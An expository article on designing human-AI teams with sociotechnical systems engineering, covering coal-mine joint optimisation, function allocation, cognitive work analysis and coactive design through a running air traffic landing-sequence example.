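# Designing human-AI teams with sociotechnical systems engineering: authority, handoffs, decision loops and validation by simulation

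## What has to be designed in a human-AI team

A human-AI team consists of at least one person and at least one AI system that must coordinate to finish a job. Engineers are building prototypes for cockpits and control towers, and researchers study such teams in hospitals, military units and video games. The AI is only one part of the design. People also need roles and training, someone has to write procedures for when things go wrong, and an organisation has to be accountable for the result. Sociotechnical systems engineering designs all of this together. It combines a theory of work that began in British coal mines around 1950 with systems engineering, the discipline that spacecraft builders use to get from a statement of need to a working product.

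### Coal mines and joint optimisation

A sociotechnical system is the people, technology, procedures and organisation that produce a result together. The idea came from the Tavistock Institute of Human Relations in London, which in 1949 was looking for working practices that would raise productivity without much new capital. *The evolution of socio-technical systems* (Trist, 1981) gives a first-hand account. In the newly nationalised mines, productivity lagged behind mechanisation, men were leaving, and absenteeism averaged 20 percent. Ken Bamforth, a former miner training at the institute, went back to his old colliery in South Yorkshire and found that the men on a new seam, the Haighmoor, worked in groups that swapped roles and shifts and largely managed themselves. Trist saw high output, few accidents and little absence there. Elsewhere in the pit, mechanised "longwall" mining had divided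 the work into single-task jobs that supervisors had to coordinate.

Impressions from a visit are weak evidence, but Trist, Higgin and colleagues later reported measurements in *Alternative Work Organizations* from two longwall faces in the same seam at neighbouring pits. Both crews used the same cutting technology and filled the same task roles, with 38 men on one face and 41 on the other. On the conventional face, 14 groups each did one main task and drew separate pay for it. On the "composite" face, the whole crew shared one pay note, rotated through the tasks and took joint responsibility for the full daily cycle of cutting and loading the coal and moving the equipment forward.

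| | Conventional face | Composite face |
|---|---|---|
| Working time spent outside the production cycle | 32% | under 1% |
| Cycles running late at the end of the loading shift | 69% | 5% |
| Shifts lost to absence | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Output per man-shift | 3.5 tons | 5.3 tons |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

Work that one group made for another accounted for 25 of the 32 percentage points. The men who loaded coal were paid by the ton, so they cared little how their roof supports would hamper the next shift. Each group did the work it was rewarded for, but the cycle still ran late.

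The raw tonnage overstates the composite face's advantage because its coal was thicker. The last row corrects for that and for the poorer haulage on the conventional face, and a clear gap remains. Trist and colleagues thought one pair of faces could show the direction of the effect but not its size. The two faces also had different pay systems, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of pay from the effect of shared work.

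In the 1960s Trist's colleague Fred Emery named the underlying principle joint optimisation. Equipment obeys physical laws and people have their own purposes, but producing coal takes both. A designer who optimises only one therefore gets a worse overall system. Trist recalled that the National Coal Board did not dispute the findings, but would not risk disrupting the pit closures and national mechanisation agreement it had to get through.

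Xu and Gao (2024), in *An intelligent sociotechnical systems (iSTS) framework*, point out that earlier sociotechnical practitioners fitted the social side of a system to fixed technology and processes. This approach suits AI less well, because an AI system may learn, and so change while designers are still arranging people's work around it. It may also produce output that its users cannot predict or explain, and may take over some of the decisions.

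### What systems engineering adds

Designers need a method for working towards joint optimisation. NASA's *Fundamentals of Systems Engineering* gives the objective as a system that people can design, build and operate so that it does its job safely and at the best balance of cost and performance. Engineers start with requirements, which are checkable statements of what the system must do. They then choose an architecture, which is how the system is divided into parts and how those parts connect. They verify the finished product by comparing it with its requirements. They validate the product, or a model of it, by checking whether it matches the real work well enough for its intended use. An AI that must answer within two seconds, and does, passes verification, but it can still fail validation if the controller has no time to read the answer.

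People are part of the system. NASA's engineering requirements define a system as hardware, software and humans together, and NASA calls the work of fitting humans to the hardware and software "human systems integration". Under that definition, who may override an AI is as much a part of the architecture as the choice of computer.

The question of what has to be designed also needs an early answer. On a Defense Acquisition University cost curve reproduced by NASA, a project has spent only about 15 percent of its life-cycle cost by the design stage, but the design has already committed about 75 percent. The figures vary between projects, so the curve's overall shape is more useful than its exact values. In the foreword to NASA's human systems integration handbook, NASA (2021), the agency's deputy chief engineer, Joe Pellicciotti, recalled that early in his career, projects consulted manufacturing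 engineers only at the integration phase, often too late to benefit from their advice. SEBoK's *Human Systems Integration*, an entry in a reference work for systems engineers, accordingly calls for the work on people to begin while stakeholders are still stating their requirements.

Decisions about people are hard to undo because they affect many other parts of the system. Suppose a developer builds an AI adviser for one controller's screen, and trials then show that a second controller needs to see every accepted change. The developer must alter the software and the second workstation, rewrite the procedures, retrain everyone and redo part of the safety evidence. At the requirements stage, the developer could have made the same decision by adding one sentence. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US National Academies committee report with a largely military focus, finds that AI developers keep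 relearning this. Its example is a deep-learning system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, whose developers overlooked the context of use.

### The running case

An airport gives its air traffic controllers an AI that recommends a landing sequence, the order in which arriving aircraft use the runway. When an aircraft unexpectedly asks to land, the AI and the controller each work out where to fit it in, and the controller accepts, changes or ignores the AI's sequence.

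The case adapts an illustration from *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025). Larwood and colleagues state that the illustration describes no real system. It was prompted by a real event in December 2023, when a controller with a complex and heavy workload missed a chance to land a Boeing 787 sooner after its crew had declared a fuel emergency. They use the example to argue that engineers should analyse, during design and before there is anything to test, how people and AI can fail each other.

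Other people share the decisions. In an air traffic example in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), controllers make the immediate decisions for their own sectors, planning controllers coordinate traffic flow and the passing of aircraft between sectors, and supervisors decide whether the AI system is on. The running case uses all three roles.

In a variant that does not come from Larwood and colleagues, the AI may itself issue speed instructions, telling pilots to slow down or speed up to maintain the spacing between aircraft. The closest existing system is a digital assistant for remotely operated control towers. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) reports that the assistant can take certain actions unless the controller vetoes them. It is an early prototype, built for simulations with licensed controllers.

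### The basic terms

An agent is any team member, human or machine, that can act. Six more terms describe what a designer must decide about each agent.

- Ability is having the skill, information, time and resources to do a task. A controller who sequences arrivals every day may lack the ability on the afternoon when her display fails.
- Authority is what an agent is permitted to do or decide. In the basic case the AI may recommend a sequence but may not instruct an aircraft.
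- Control is the actual steering of a task at a given moment. An agent can have the authority to take control and not be using it.
- Responsibility means being the one who answers for an outcome.
- A handoff is the transfer of control or authority over a task from one agent to another, in either direction.
- A decision loop is the repeated cycle of observing, interpreting, deciding and acting that an agent runs. The controller and the AI each run one, possibly at very different speeds.

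During ordinary operation, the team member in control may not be the one with authority. *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* (2023) describes a human-centred arrangement in which control can move between human and AI, for instance when the AI malfunctions, while the human keeps the ultimate authority to decide.

*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) defines a human as in the AI's decision loop when no action goes ahead without human approval, and on the loop when the AI acts independently while the human receives updates and gives guidance. The controller is in the loop in the basic landing case but on the loop, at least for speeds, in the speed-instruction variant.

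### Why one choice forces the others

Moving the controller from in the loop to on the loop changes more than her authority. In a made-up example, 30 aircraft arrive in an hour and each needs three speed instructions, 90 in total. If the controller spends 10 seconds deciding on and speaking each instruction, they take 15 minutes of her hour. If the AI issues them instead, she appears to get those 15 minutes back.

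But she is still responsible for the spacing between aircraft, so she checks what the AI sends. At 8 seconds each, 90 checks take 12 minutes, which reduces the time she saves to 3 minutes. If she checked only every third instruction, she would spend 4 minutes checking and save 11, but 60 instructions an hour would reach pilots without a human having seen them. Somebody has to decide whether she should be responsible for those 60. If so, the design contains an authority-responsibility mismatch, meaning that one agent is authorised to perform a task while another is responsible for its outcome.

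Other people also need to be kept informed. Pilots need to know whom to call when they cannot comply with a speed instruction. The planning controller works from expected arrival times and needs to know when the AI changes them. A supervisor who switches the AI off in a busy period hands 90 instructions an hour back to a controller who may not have been following them closely, so switching it off requires a handoff procedure.

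Something similar happened in the mines. Front-line supervisors on the conventional face had to administer a price list of 170 items, compared with seven on the composite face, where the crew regulated its own work. The composite face no longer needed one of its three shift managers. Trist and colleagues reported that a number of supervisors felt their jobs had vanished. Most of them found a new job managing the boundary between the coal face and the rest of the pit.

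Permission to intervene gives a person little control by itself. According to the National Academies, a NATO working group concluded that a person has meaningful control over an AI system only if they have freedom of choice, can affect what the system does, have time to do so, understand the situation well enough, and can predict the system's behaviour. A manager can grant freedom of choice by writing a rule, but the other four conditions depend on the interface, the pace of the traffic and the controller's other duties.

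### Teammate or tool

People disagree about whether to call the AI a teammate. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman opposes the word because it suggests a perfect partner, which designers may be unable to deliver, and so could mislead users. He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make clear that the AI serves human goals and that humans stay in control. The National Academies committee conceded in its report that the AI systems of 2022 fell well short of good teammates, but defended the metaphor because it directs designers to coordination, mutual support and back-up, which a helmet or a map does not need. It noted that soldiers already work with dogs, and it rejected the idea that teammates must have equal authority. One proposed way to separate tools from teammates, which *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* takes from European aviation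 guidance, is to distinguish an AI that completes tasks when asked from one that takes the initiative and negotiates. Researchers use the term more loosely. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 experimental papers into five distinct kinds of team and doubted that findings carry over from one kind to another. They also found that the usual definitions give little help in telling a teammate from a tool. Shneiderman and the committee agree that the human should be in charge, so they disagree mostly about what the word leads users and designers to expect. Whichever term is used, a designer of the landing system has to specify who may issue a speed instruction and who checks it.

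### The order of work

Designers start with the work itself, then design the team, and then test it. Each step produces something the next one needs.

| Step | What it produces |
|---|---|
| Describe the work | An account of what landing aircraft in sequence requires, whoever does it |
| Find the dependencies | A map of where the controller and the AI need each other's information or help |
| Assign authority and responsibility | For each task, the agent that may do it and the one that answers for it |
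| Map the decision loops | A diagram of each agent's cycle and the points where the cycles meet |
| Design the handoffs | For each transfer, its trigger, the information that must go with it and the time it needs |
| Record the team in the system model | One model that ties roles, tasks and messages to requirements |
| Check that people can supervise | An estimate of the load that each supervisory duty adds, and a list of duties that nobody could carry out |
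| Look for unsafe combinations of actions | A list of hazards and the rules that would prevent them |
| Simulate by computer | Predictions over many traffic situations, with the people modelled too |
| Test with people in simulators | Observations of real controllers using the design |

Designers rarely get through the list in one pass. If the supervision check shows that no controller can follow 90 speed instructions an hour, they change the assignment of authority and then recheck the loops and handoffs that depended on it. This takes a few days while the design is still on paper, but much longer once the training courses have started.

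## Describing the work before dividing it

Landing aircraft in sequence involves the same work whoever does it: predicting when each aircraft will arrive, choosing the order, keeping the aircraft apart and noticing when one of them cannot wait. If an analyst writes this down before naming any agents, designers can compare several ways of dividing the work, whereas a description based on existing jobs already assumes one. A recent task analysis by MITRE, a US research organisation, for the Federal Aviation Administration describes air traffic work by position, from radar controllers to operations supervisors. That suits its aim of improving procedures, training and displays, but a designer deciding what to give an AI needs a description that does not assume those positions. *Human-Centered Automation as Effective Work Design* (Pritchett and Feigh, 2013) accordingly separates the problem into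 designing the work and then allocating it among the agents.

### Leftover allocation

Designers have often started from the machine instead. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues listed what people do better, such as improvising and using judgement, and what machines do better, such as fast calculation and repetitive work. A designer who uses the list assigns each function to people or machines, depending on which do it better.

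The comparison needs data that designers rarely have. Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 1985 review by Price, who complained that such methods presumed large amounts of human performance data, calibrated to the conditions of each new design. More than 30 years earlier, Fitts had called for research to collect such data. The list also treats abilities as fixed, but *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) points out that they change with the circumstances. An AI may produce a better landing order than a person in steady traffic, but a worse one after a pilot reports a problem that is missing from the AI's data.

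In practice many designers skip the comparison. They automate whatever the technology permits and assume that people will do the rest. *Requirements for effective function allocation* (Feigh and Pritchett, 2014) calls this leftover allocation, a term it takes from Bailey. The machine gets the standard cases, because engineers can define those clearly, while people have to both watch for exceptions and handle them. Research has repeatedly found that people are bad at this kind of monitoring, and Fitts had suggested that machines should monitor people instead.

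Johnson's *Methodology to Support Dynamic Function Allocation Policies*, a Georgia Tech report to NASA, describes a possible future cockpit in which air traffic instructions go by data link straight into the flight computer. The automation steers the aircraft and calculates its path. The pilot still runs the checklists, and sets the flaps, landing gear and speed brakes because nobody has automated them. The pilot is also expected to verify that the computer has the right route and is following it, although no one has explicitly assigned that job. Each task is reasonable, but together they hardly form a coherent role.

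A popular scale of ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic, grades what the machine does, so it does not solve this. Feigh and Pritchett note that a person may keep overriding a highly automated system, while a busy person may obey a system that only makes suggestions. So knowing that the landing AI "only recommends" does not establish who decides the sequence on a busy afternoon.

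### Cognitive work analysis

The best-developed method for describing work without assigning it is cognitive work analysis. It grew out of research on nuclear power safety by Jens Rasmussen's group at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory in the 1960s. Naikar (2012), in *Cognitive Work Analysis*, recounts that the group could build extremely reliable hardware, yet accidents still happened. The researchers examined 29 nuclear cases and 100 from air transport, and attributed about three quarters of the accidents to human error. The errors occurred in unfamiliar situations that no procedure covered, because designers could not have anticipated them. In nearly all cases, the workers could have coped if they had known the actual state of the system.

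The method therefore describes constraints, the limits that effective action must respect in any situation, and leaves the sequence of steps open. A recording of people at work is a poor substitute for this description. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* cites the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who recorded in detail how a US Navy crew worked out its ship's position. When the ship's gyrocompass failed, the crew reorganised the task considerably, in a way the earlier record did not cover. A recording also cannot show how people would work with an AI they do not have yet.

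Cognitive work analysis has five parts, and the first three name no agents.

The analyst describes the work domain with an abstraction hierarchy, which links the system's purposes to its physical resources through intermediate levels. In the example below, the separation minima and the ways of delaying an aircraft come from *Design and Evaluation of a Visual Interface* (Bakker, 2019), a Delft master's thesis. It studies controllers who merge Schiphol arrivals south of Amsterdam, before the final approach. The rest of the example is made up for the running case.

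| Level | Landing aircraft in sequence |
|---|---|
| Purposes | Land arriving aircraft safely and without needless delay |
| Values and priorities | Separation of 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet; fuel left on landing; minutes of delay |
| Functions | Predict arrival times; set the landing order; space the aircraft; judge how urgent a request is |
| What the resources can do | Lengthen or shorten a path, change speed, circle in a holding pattern, detect positions, carry speech |
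| Physical resources | Runway, airspace, aircraft and their fuel, radar, radios |

Reading up the table shows why something is done, and reading down shows how. For example, an aircraft slows down to get the spacing right, which preserves separation and so lets everyone land safely. The table lists three means of spacing aircraft: a different path, a different speed or a hold. Bakker reports that the Amsterdam controllers mainly adjust paths, and often fall back on holding because their sector is small. The designer can see from the table, before anyone writes any software, that an AI that can only issue speed instructions would leave path changes and holds to the controller.

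A contextual activity template shows which functions arise in which situations. In this made-up example, "usual" means that the function normally occurs in that situation, and "possible" means that it can.

| Function | Steady arrivals | Unexpected landing request | Runway closed at short notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict arrival times | Usual | Usual | Possible |
| Set the landing order | Usual | Usual | Possible |
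| Space the aircraft | Usual | Usual | Usual |
| Judge how urgent a request is | No | Usual | Usual |

An unexpected request involves all four functions at once, so a trial in steady traffic would miss the hardest case. When the runway closes, aircraft burn fuel while they wait and crews may start asking for priority, but nobody can predict landing times until there is a reopening time. An AI that depends on those predictions would be of little help during that wait. The template doesn't include an AI at this stage, so the analyst has to add a column for "AI fails" after allocating the work.

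The analyst can then use a template called a decision ladder to list the questions an agent must answer for each function. After an unexpected request, the agent might need to know how much fuel is left, which gaps the aircraft could fit into, whom that would delay, and whether the crew has followed the instruction.

There is usually more than one strategy for answering such questions. Suppose six aircraft are already in sequence and the pilot of a seventh asks to land. A controller who keeps the existing order has seven places to put the new aircraft. A computer could compare all 5,040 possible orders of the seven aircraft. People under time pressure avoid such laborious strategies, but the analyst still lists them because a machine might use them.

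The two kinds can also be combined. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* describes a military transport study by Roth and colleagues in which changing circumstances, such as a shift in the commander's priorities, usually made the machine's schedules obsolete. When people could adjust the settings behind the schedules and add their own, they considered a wider range of options than they might have found alone. This is an argument for letting the controller in the landing case change what the AI optimises, as well as accept or reject its answer.

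**The organisation of the work.** Only now does the analyst ask who could do what.

**The agents' competencies.** The last part is to work out what skills and knowledge the possible agents would need. A controller who may have to take spacing back from the AI needs to keep practising it, even if the AI normally does it.

Researchers have applied the method to air traffic. Klomp used an abstraction hierarchy to explore a future form of control based on planned trajectories, and Capiot and Korn analysed air traffic management without sectors in *Cognitive Work Analysis of the Sectorless ATM Concept*. The strongest evidence for the method concerns displays. Naikar cites controlled experiments in several kinds of system in which people performed better with displays derived from the analysis than with existing ones.

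Bakker's own test gave less clear results. Her display, which used the same design approach, helped semi-professional participants judge whether an aircraft would meet an altitude restriction, and they tended to give fewer commands in difficult scenarios. But some seemed overwhelmed by the information at times. For uses other than displays, such as designing teams, Naikar found that the method had influenced industrial projects but lacked empirical evaluation. She also called it hard to learn and to do well.

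### Many organisations or one

The standard fourth part looks at how people share work in familiar types of situation. Neelam Naikar and Ben Elix, of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, think this is too narrow because the unfamiliar situations are the dangerous ones. In *Integrated System Design* (2016), they propose a diagram of work organisation possibilities, which shows all the work each agent can do without fixing who will do it on the day.

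To draw the diagram, the analyst applies six criteria to each piece of work: compliance with rules, safety and reliability, access to information and controls, competence, coordination, and workload. The first four rule out the most options, since many of their limits hold in any situation. Coordination and workload seldom rule out an option permanently, because people will accept a heavy load or extra talking when necessary.

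Naikar and Elix analysed the work on a future maritime surveillance aircraft for the Royal Australian Air Force. Only crew at a window can sight a target, and four stations have windows. With one person at each station, any one or more of the four could do the sighting, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possibilities. A rough count for all the work on the aircraft came to about 10²⁷ possibilities.

The running case is much smaller. We assume that the AI cannot hear the radio, so it cannot judge what a crew says about its fuel, and that the planning controller cannot transmit to pilots.

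| Function | Controller | Planning controller | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict arrival times | Can | Can | Can |
| Set the landing order | Can | Can | Can |
| Space the aircraft | Can | No | Can |
| Judge how urgent a request is | Can | Can | No |

There are seven ways to assign a function among three agents and three ways to assign one between two, so the table permits 7 × 7 × 3 × 3 = 441 organisations. The table omits the supervisor because she performs none of the four functions. Her decision to switch the AI on or off would not exist without the AI.

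Naikar bases the case for keeping so many possibilities open on field studies of people who reorganise themselves. US aircraft carriers have a rigid formal hierarchy, but during complex operations junior personnel make critical decisions without waiting for approval. At a fire, the first captain to arrive takes command and builds an organisation as others turn up, and informal authority can pass to whoever knows most about the problem. In an operating theatre, an anaesthetist may help the scrub nurse when the circulating nurse is busy. Nobody plans these changes in detail beforehand. Naikar and Elix conclude that displays, training and automation should allow these changes.

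The studies make a good case that human teams reorganise and often need to, but they are weaker evidence about teams that include an AI. The anaesthetist can see that the nurse needs help, and feels some obligation to give it. Feigh and Pritchett point out that automation has no sense of responsibility and has traditionally been unable to tell whether a colleague would welcome an interruption. Naikar and Elix acknowledged that their approach still needed validation. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* says that nobody had yet demonstrated cognitive work analysis as a way to design self-organising human-AI systems, and warns that the effort could be large.

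Engineers object for a different reason, that they need something definite to verify. They can test "the controller approves every change to the landing order" but not "whoever is best placed approves it". Naikar and Elix partly answer this by arguing that the design need only support each piece of work an agent can do, however the team combines the pieces. In the landing case that means ten checks, one for each "can" in the table, instead of 441. The ten checks might establish that both the controller and the AI can space aircraft, but they would not prevent both from slowing the same aircraft, or each from leaving it to the other.

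Johnson mentions a middle course, in which designers define a small set of allocations in advance and the team picks the one that fits. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* objects that any such set covers only the situations designers have anticipated. This limitation matters a great deal at a wildfire but less at a runway, where rules and equipment already prevent most improvisation and pilots need to know whose instructions to follow. For the landing system, a default allocation with a few named alternatives seems better. Designers can still use the diagram to check that no display or training course stops the controller from taking work back.

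### Testing an allocation

Choosing the default requires a standard to judge it by. Feigh and Pritchett set five requirements that any allocation should meet, rather than looking for a single best one.

1. Each agent can perform every function it receives.
2. Each agent can perform all its functions together, under realistic conditions.
3. The team can carry out the allocation with a reasonable amount of teamwork.
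4. The allocation supports the dynamics of the work, including the ways in which one agent's actions affect another's.
5. Designers choose the allocation deliberately, and early.

The third requirement depends on the difference between taskwork and teamwork. Taskwork is the work the goal requires no matter who does it, such as spacing the aircraft. Teamwork is the coordination that each way of dividing the work creates, such as telling the AI about a fuel shortage or checking what it has sent to pilots. Someone must have time for this coordination. *Function allocation for humans and automation in the context of team dynamics* criticizes most allocation methods for comparing individual humans with individual machines, although the purpose is to design a team.

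In both candidate versions of the landing system, the controller settles the landing order. She also gives pilots their speeds in the basic version, while the AI does this in the variant. In steady traffic, the variant saves her a little time even if she checks every instruction. An unexpected landing request is a harder test. The made-up figures below show the controller's work in seconds.

| Controller's work after the request | AI recommends | AI issues speeds |
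|---|---|---|
| Judge how urgent it is | 20 | 20 |
| Enter the fuel state for the AI | 15 | 15 |
| Read and settle the new order | 20 | 20 |
| Give five speed instructions | 50 | 0 |
| Check five speed instructions | 0 | 40 |
| Tell the planning controller | 10 | 10 |
| **Total** | **115** | **105** |
| Extra if one pilot cannot comply | 10 | 30 |
| **Total with one refusal** | **125** | **135** |

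Letting the AI issue speeds saves ten seconds if every pilot complies. If one refuses, the controller must find out what the AI asked for and why, and the arrangement then takes more time than it saves. Even without a refusal, the time she spends on teamwork (entering, checking and telling) rises from 25 seconds to 65. Feigh and Pritchett describe a similar pattern in cockpits, where automation lowers the average workload, but when a controller changes the route, the crew may have to do a burst of programming while also answering the controller and finding new charts.

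The recommending AI does reasonably well on the first requirement, as long as the controller still judges urgency. The speed-issuing AI may be able to calculate speeds, but it leaves the controller with monitoring that people do badly. Its problem under the fourth requirement is that it separates two functions that affect each other, so the AI may still be spacing aircraft for the old order while the controller is rearranging it. Feigh and Pritchett give the example of a pilot who controls an aircraft's pitch while an automatic throttle controls its speed. Each change by one disturbs the other, so the pilot has to keep compensating.

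Human controllers sometimes avoid this problem by dividing the traffic instead of the functions. Bakker writes that when many aircraft are inbound south of Amsterdam, one controller can take all of them while another handles the other traffic. Designers could try something similar, with the AI ordering and spacing routine arrivals while the controller handles any aircraft that needs special treatment. The two streams would still share a runway, so the controller and the AI would have to agree on which aircraft gets each gap.

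None of the three arrangements is best at everything, which fits Pritchett and Feigh's conclusion that no single design can maximise all the qualities people want from human-centred automation. On these figures, recommending is the safer default, and issuing speeds might be one of the named alternatives for steady traffic. The fifth requirement is easy to meet before anything is built. Feigh and Pritchett warn that a project team may later try to fix a bad allocation with procedures and training instead.

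The hierarchy, template and diagram are static. They show which functions exist and who could perform them, but not when each one starts, how long it takes or how much work piles up. The table of seconds adds made-up durations but no start times. It assumes that the controller can finish one item before the next arrives, but a pilot may call while she is typing, and the AI may revise the order while she is reading it. *Modeling human-automation function allocation (2014)*, a companion to Feigh and Pritchett's requirements, combines static analysis with computer simulation because problems in tightly coupled work often appear only once the work is under way. Analysts can find some of the coupling on paper by going through each task and asking which agent needs the other's information or help.

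## Finding where people and AI depend on each other

Coactive design is a method for asking that question systematically. It comes from robotics, where engineers usually try to make a machine need less help. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) focus instead on how agents depend on each other, meaning what each one needs from the other and how it will get it. They had already worked on machines whose autonomy changes during a task, and had found it hard to predict how a change would affect the rest of the system. For example, a more independent landing AI might leave the controller less aware of what the AI is doing.

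In coactive design, an agent is dependent when it lacks an ability that a task requires. The dependence is required, or "hard", if the task cannot go ahead without help. An agent has an opportunistic, or "soft", dependence when it could manage without help but help would make the team faster or more reliable. The landing AI cannot hear the radio, so it has a required dependence on the controller for anything a crew says about its fuel. The controller can find a gap in the traffic by herself, but the AI may notice one that she missed, so her dependence on it is opportunistic. Johnson and colleagues suspect that great teams differ from good ones in how well they handle opportunistic dependence, but the only evidence they offer is their own observations.

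Meeting one dependence often creates another. Their example is a blind person who gets a guide dog for navigation and then needs a way to tell the dog where to go. Similarly, once the controller starts typing fuel states into the AI, she needs to know whether it has used them.

### Observability, predictability and directability

Designers support a dependence by giving the agents enough of three properties.

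- Observability means that other agents can see and interpret what they need to know about an agent's status, and about its knowledge of the task, the team and the surroundings.
- Predictability means that an agent behaves regularly enough for others to rely on its actions when they plan their own.
- Directability means that agents can influence each other's behaviour, whether by a command, a suggestion or a warning.

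All three apply in both directions. The AI has to be able to observe what the controller has decided, and it mildly directs her when it warns her that two aircraft are getting too close. Too much information can be as harmful as too little, and some participants in Bakker's display test had too much.

### The interdependence analysis table

The method's main tool is a table that analysts fill in from left to right. The first columns break the task into subtasks, much as an ordinary task analysis does. The next column lists the abilities each subtask needs, which Johnson and colleagues call capacities. These include sensing, interpreting, deciding and acting. If a subtask needs several capacities, each gets its own row.

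The remaining columns set out alternative ways for the team to do the work. Each alternative names a different agent as the performer and the others as supporters. The analyst then colours every cell, and the colours mean different things for performers and supporters.

| Colour | Performer | Supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it alone | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with complete reliability | Could make the work more reliable |
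| Orange | Can contribute, but needs help | Must help |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

A red supporter does not matter when the performer is green and needs no help, but it signals a risk when the performer is yellow, because nobody can make up for the performer's errors.

Here are four rows for the running case, after an aircraft has unexpectedly asked to land. The colours are made up, and the table is kept small by leaving out the planning controller. "Performs" means doing the work, whether or not the agent has the final say.

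| Subtask | Ability needed | AI performs | Controller supports | Controller performs | AI supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set the landing order | Know the aircraft's fuel state | Orange | Orange | Green | Red |
| Set the landing order | Find gaps it could fit into | Green | Red | Yellow | Yellow |
| Set the landing order | Know which order is in force | Orange | Orange | Green | Green |
| Space the aircraft | Notice that a pilot has not complied | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |

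The last row is yellow throughout because the two agents miss different things. The AI can see on radar that an aircraft has not slowed down, but it cannot hear a pilot refuse. The controller hears the refusal, but when busy she may overlook a pilot who accepts the instruction and then does not follow it. A designer would probably want both of them watching.

### From a row to a requirement

The table shows which kinds of help are possible, and designers choose which to support. For each one, they ask who needs to observe what, who needs to predict what, and who needs to direct whom. Johnson and colleagues demonstrate this with a robot from Terrence Fong's 2001 thesis. The robot could avoid obstacles but could not always tell whether one was passable, which a person could help it judge. The person had to see the obstacle (observability), the robot had to ask before going on (predictability),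 and the answer had to change what the robot did (directability). Fong met all three requirements with a handheld screen that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided for itself.

The fuel row is similar. The AI needs a fuel state that only the controller has heard. She needs to see which figure the AI is using and to know when it will ask for one. A developer could build and test the following requirement: "When an unscheduled aircraft asks to land, the AI shall request its fuel state, and shall mark any sequence calculated without one as provisional."

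The row about the order in force leads to a requirement that a plain list of duties would miss. Such a list might state that the AI recommends an order, the controller decides, and the controller gives pilots their speeds. It would assign every duty but leave out how the AI learns what the controller decided. Suppose the AI recommends landing the new aircraft third, and the controller decides on fourth and tells the pilots by radio. The AI cannot hear her, so it will base its next recommendation on an order that nobody is flying, at least until the aircraft have moved far enough for radar to show the difference. The orange cells point to the missing requirement: "The controller shall be able to put an order into force with one action, and the AI shall calculate its next recommendation from that order."

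Several mechanisms could meet this requirement. The simplest is a button. Speech recognition on the controller's radio calls would save her an action but would sometimes get her words wrong. Johnson and colleagues regard the choice as more of an art than a science, and they judge a mechanism mainly by whether it is sufficient.

Designers then have to check how the new mechanism affects the rest of the table. If the controller accepts the AI's order by pressing a button, the AI might swap two aircraft just before she presses it, and she would put into effect an order she had never seen. So the displayed order has to stay fixed until she accepts or dismisses it, and a signal has to tell her when a newer one is available. Designers repeat these steps, identifying dependences, building support for them and evaluating the change, until they stop finding problems like this.

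### Interviews that supply the contents

Only practitioners know much of what goes into the table. The MITRE handbook *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) describes a 90-minute interview for collecting this knowledge. The interview was not written for this table, but its ten themes include observability, predictability and directability. The handbook recommends interviewing at least three to five experts in each role. For the landing system's three human roles, that would mean 9 to 15 interviews, or roughly 14 to 23 hours before any analysis.

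In the first half hour, the interviewer describes the planned system, which the expert has never used, and asks what the three to five main tasks of the job are and which are mentally hardest. The interviewer also asks how the expert uses existing automation and has the expert describe a difficult situation they faced, such as having to decide without the necessary information. Experts tend to describe their work vaguely unless they talk about real incidents.

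The remaining hour covers the details of teamwork. To learn about observability, the interviewer might ask about a time when the expert was confused about what a system was doing. For predictability, the guide suggests asking what is critical to know about what might happen next, and whether "next" means minutes, hours or days. For directability, experts recall a plan they had to improvise and explain what they would need to understand to redirect a machine teammate. Other questions, such as when the expert was overloaded and had to ask for help, suit the table's supporter columns particularly well.

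Analysts sort the answers by theme and turn them into requirements. In interviews about an Army planning tool, one expert wanted to be able to override the software's analysis of a route, because a dry creek bed might be impassable after three days of rain. An engineer would be unlikely to think of that need without asking. Analysts can also start from the guide's general requirements and make them specific. For an automated telescope, the general requirement that operators can redirect the automation's tasks became two specific ones. Operators must be able to change the scan pattern, and they must be able to intervene if the system starts closing the dome.

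McDermott and colleagues also tested a related set of questions, designed for evaluating existing systems, on a prototype for commanding unmanned vehicles. The answers showed, for instance, that plans started by the software appeared on a list and users had to investigate why. Answers became shorter and less useful as the written questionnaire went on, so the guide recommends asking the questions in person. The trial shows that such questions can find gaps in a design, but it did not compare them with another method.

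### Robots and Marines

The 2014 paper's main example is a robotics competition run by DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency. Johnson was on the team from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), which based its system on coactive design. Twenty-six teams from eight countries qualified to operate a simulated humanoid robot remotely, with a delay of at least half a second. In one task, the robot had to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve.

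The table helped the team decide what to build. With that delay, an operator could do little to help the robot balance, so the engineers put a lot of effort into reliable walking software. They wrote no software for recognising the hose, because the operator could do that easily. The operator placed a virtual hose in a three-dimensional model to show the robot where the real one was. The operator and the robot could each position the robot's hand for grasping, but neither was completely reliable at it, so the team supported both options.

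An attempt to automate the grasp shows why the method includes an evaluation of each change. The team recorded a successful sequence of movements and replayed it as a script, which repeatedly failed. The robot could not verify its own grasp, and the script gave the operator no chance to check it. The team then let the operator step through the script, but the operator still had to start again after any failure. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step. The team used about 50 scripts over its five hose runs in the competition, and half of the scripts ran without intervention. Eight scripts failed, and the team recovered each time.

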